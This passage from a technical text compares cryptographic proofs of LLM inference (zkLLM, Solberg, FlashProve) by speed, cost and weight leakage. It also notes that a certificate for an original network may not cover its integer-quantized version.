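The time needed to prove a run has fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for an earlier system, zkLLM, to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg proves 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the tokens. It is also not zero-knowledge and would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg describes FlashProve, an Anthropic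 system that hides the weights and proves about 111 tokens per second for a larger model, in windows of 1,024 tokens.

The proof covers the integer network, which can behave differently from the original. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the bfloat16 model at 86.3% of positions. Yoon and colleagues define the error of such a conversion as an average over typical inputs. A low average is useful for judging quality, but it doesn't show that the original network's certificate also holds for the integer network, because a certificate has to hold for every input in its region.

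Verifying the integer network itself would fix this, because the certificate and the proof of execution would then cover the same function and t would be zero. The bit-exact integer verifiers described earlier could do this for a small classifier if they encoded the same rounding rules and lookup tables. But those verifiers have handled only small networks, while proofs of execution already cover models with 32 billion parameters.
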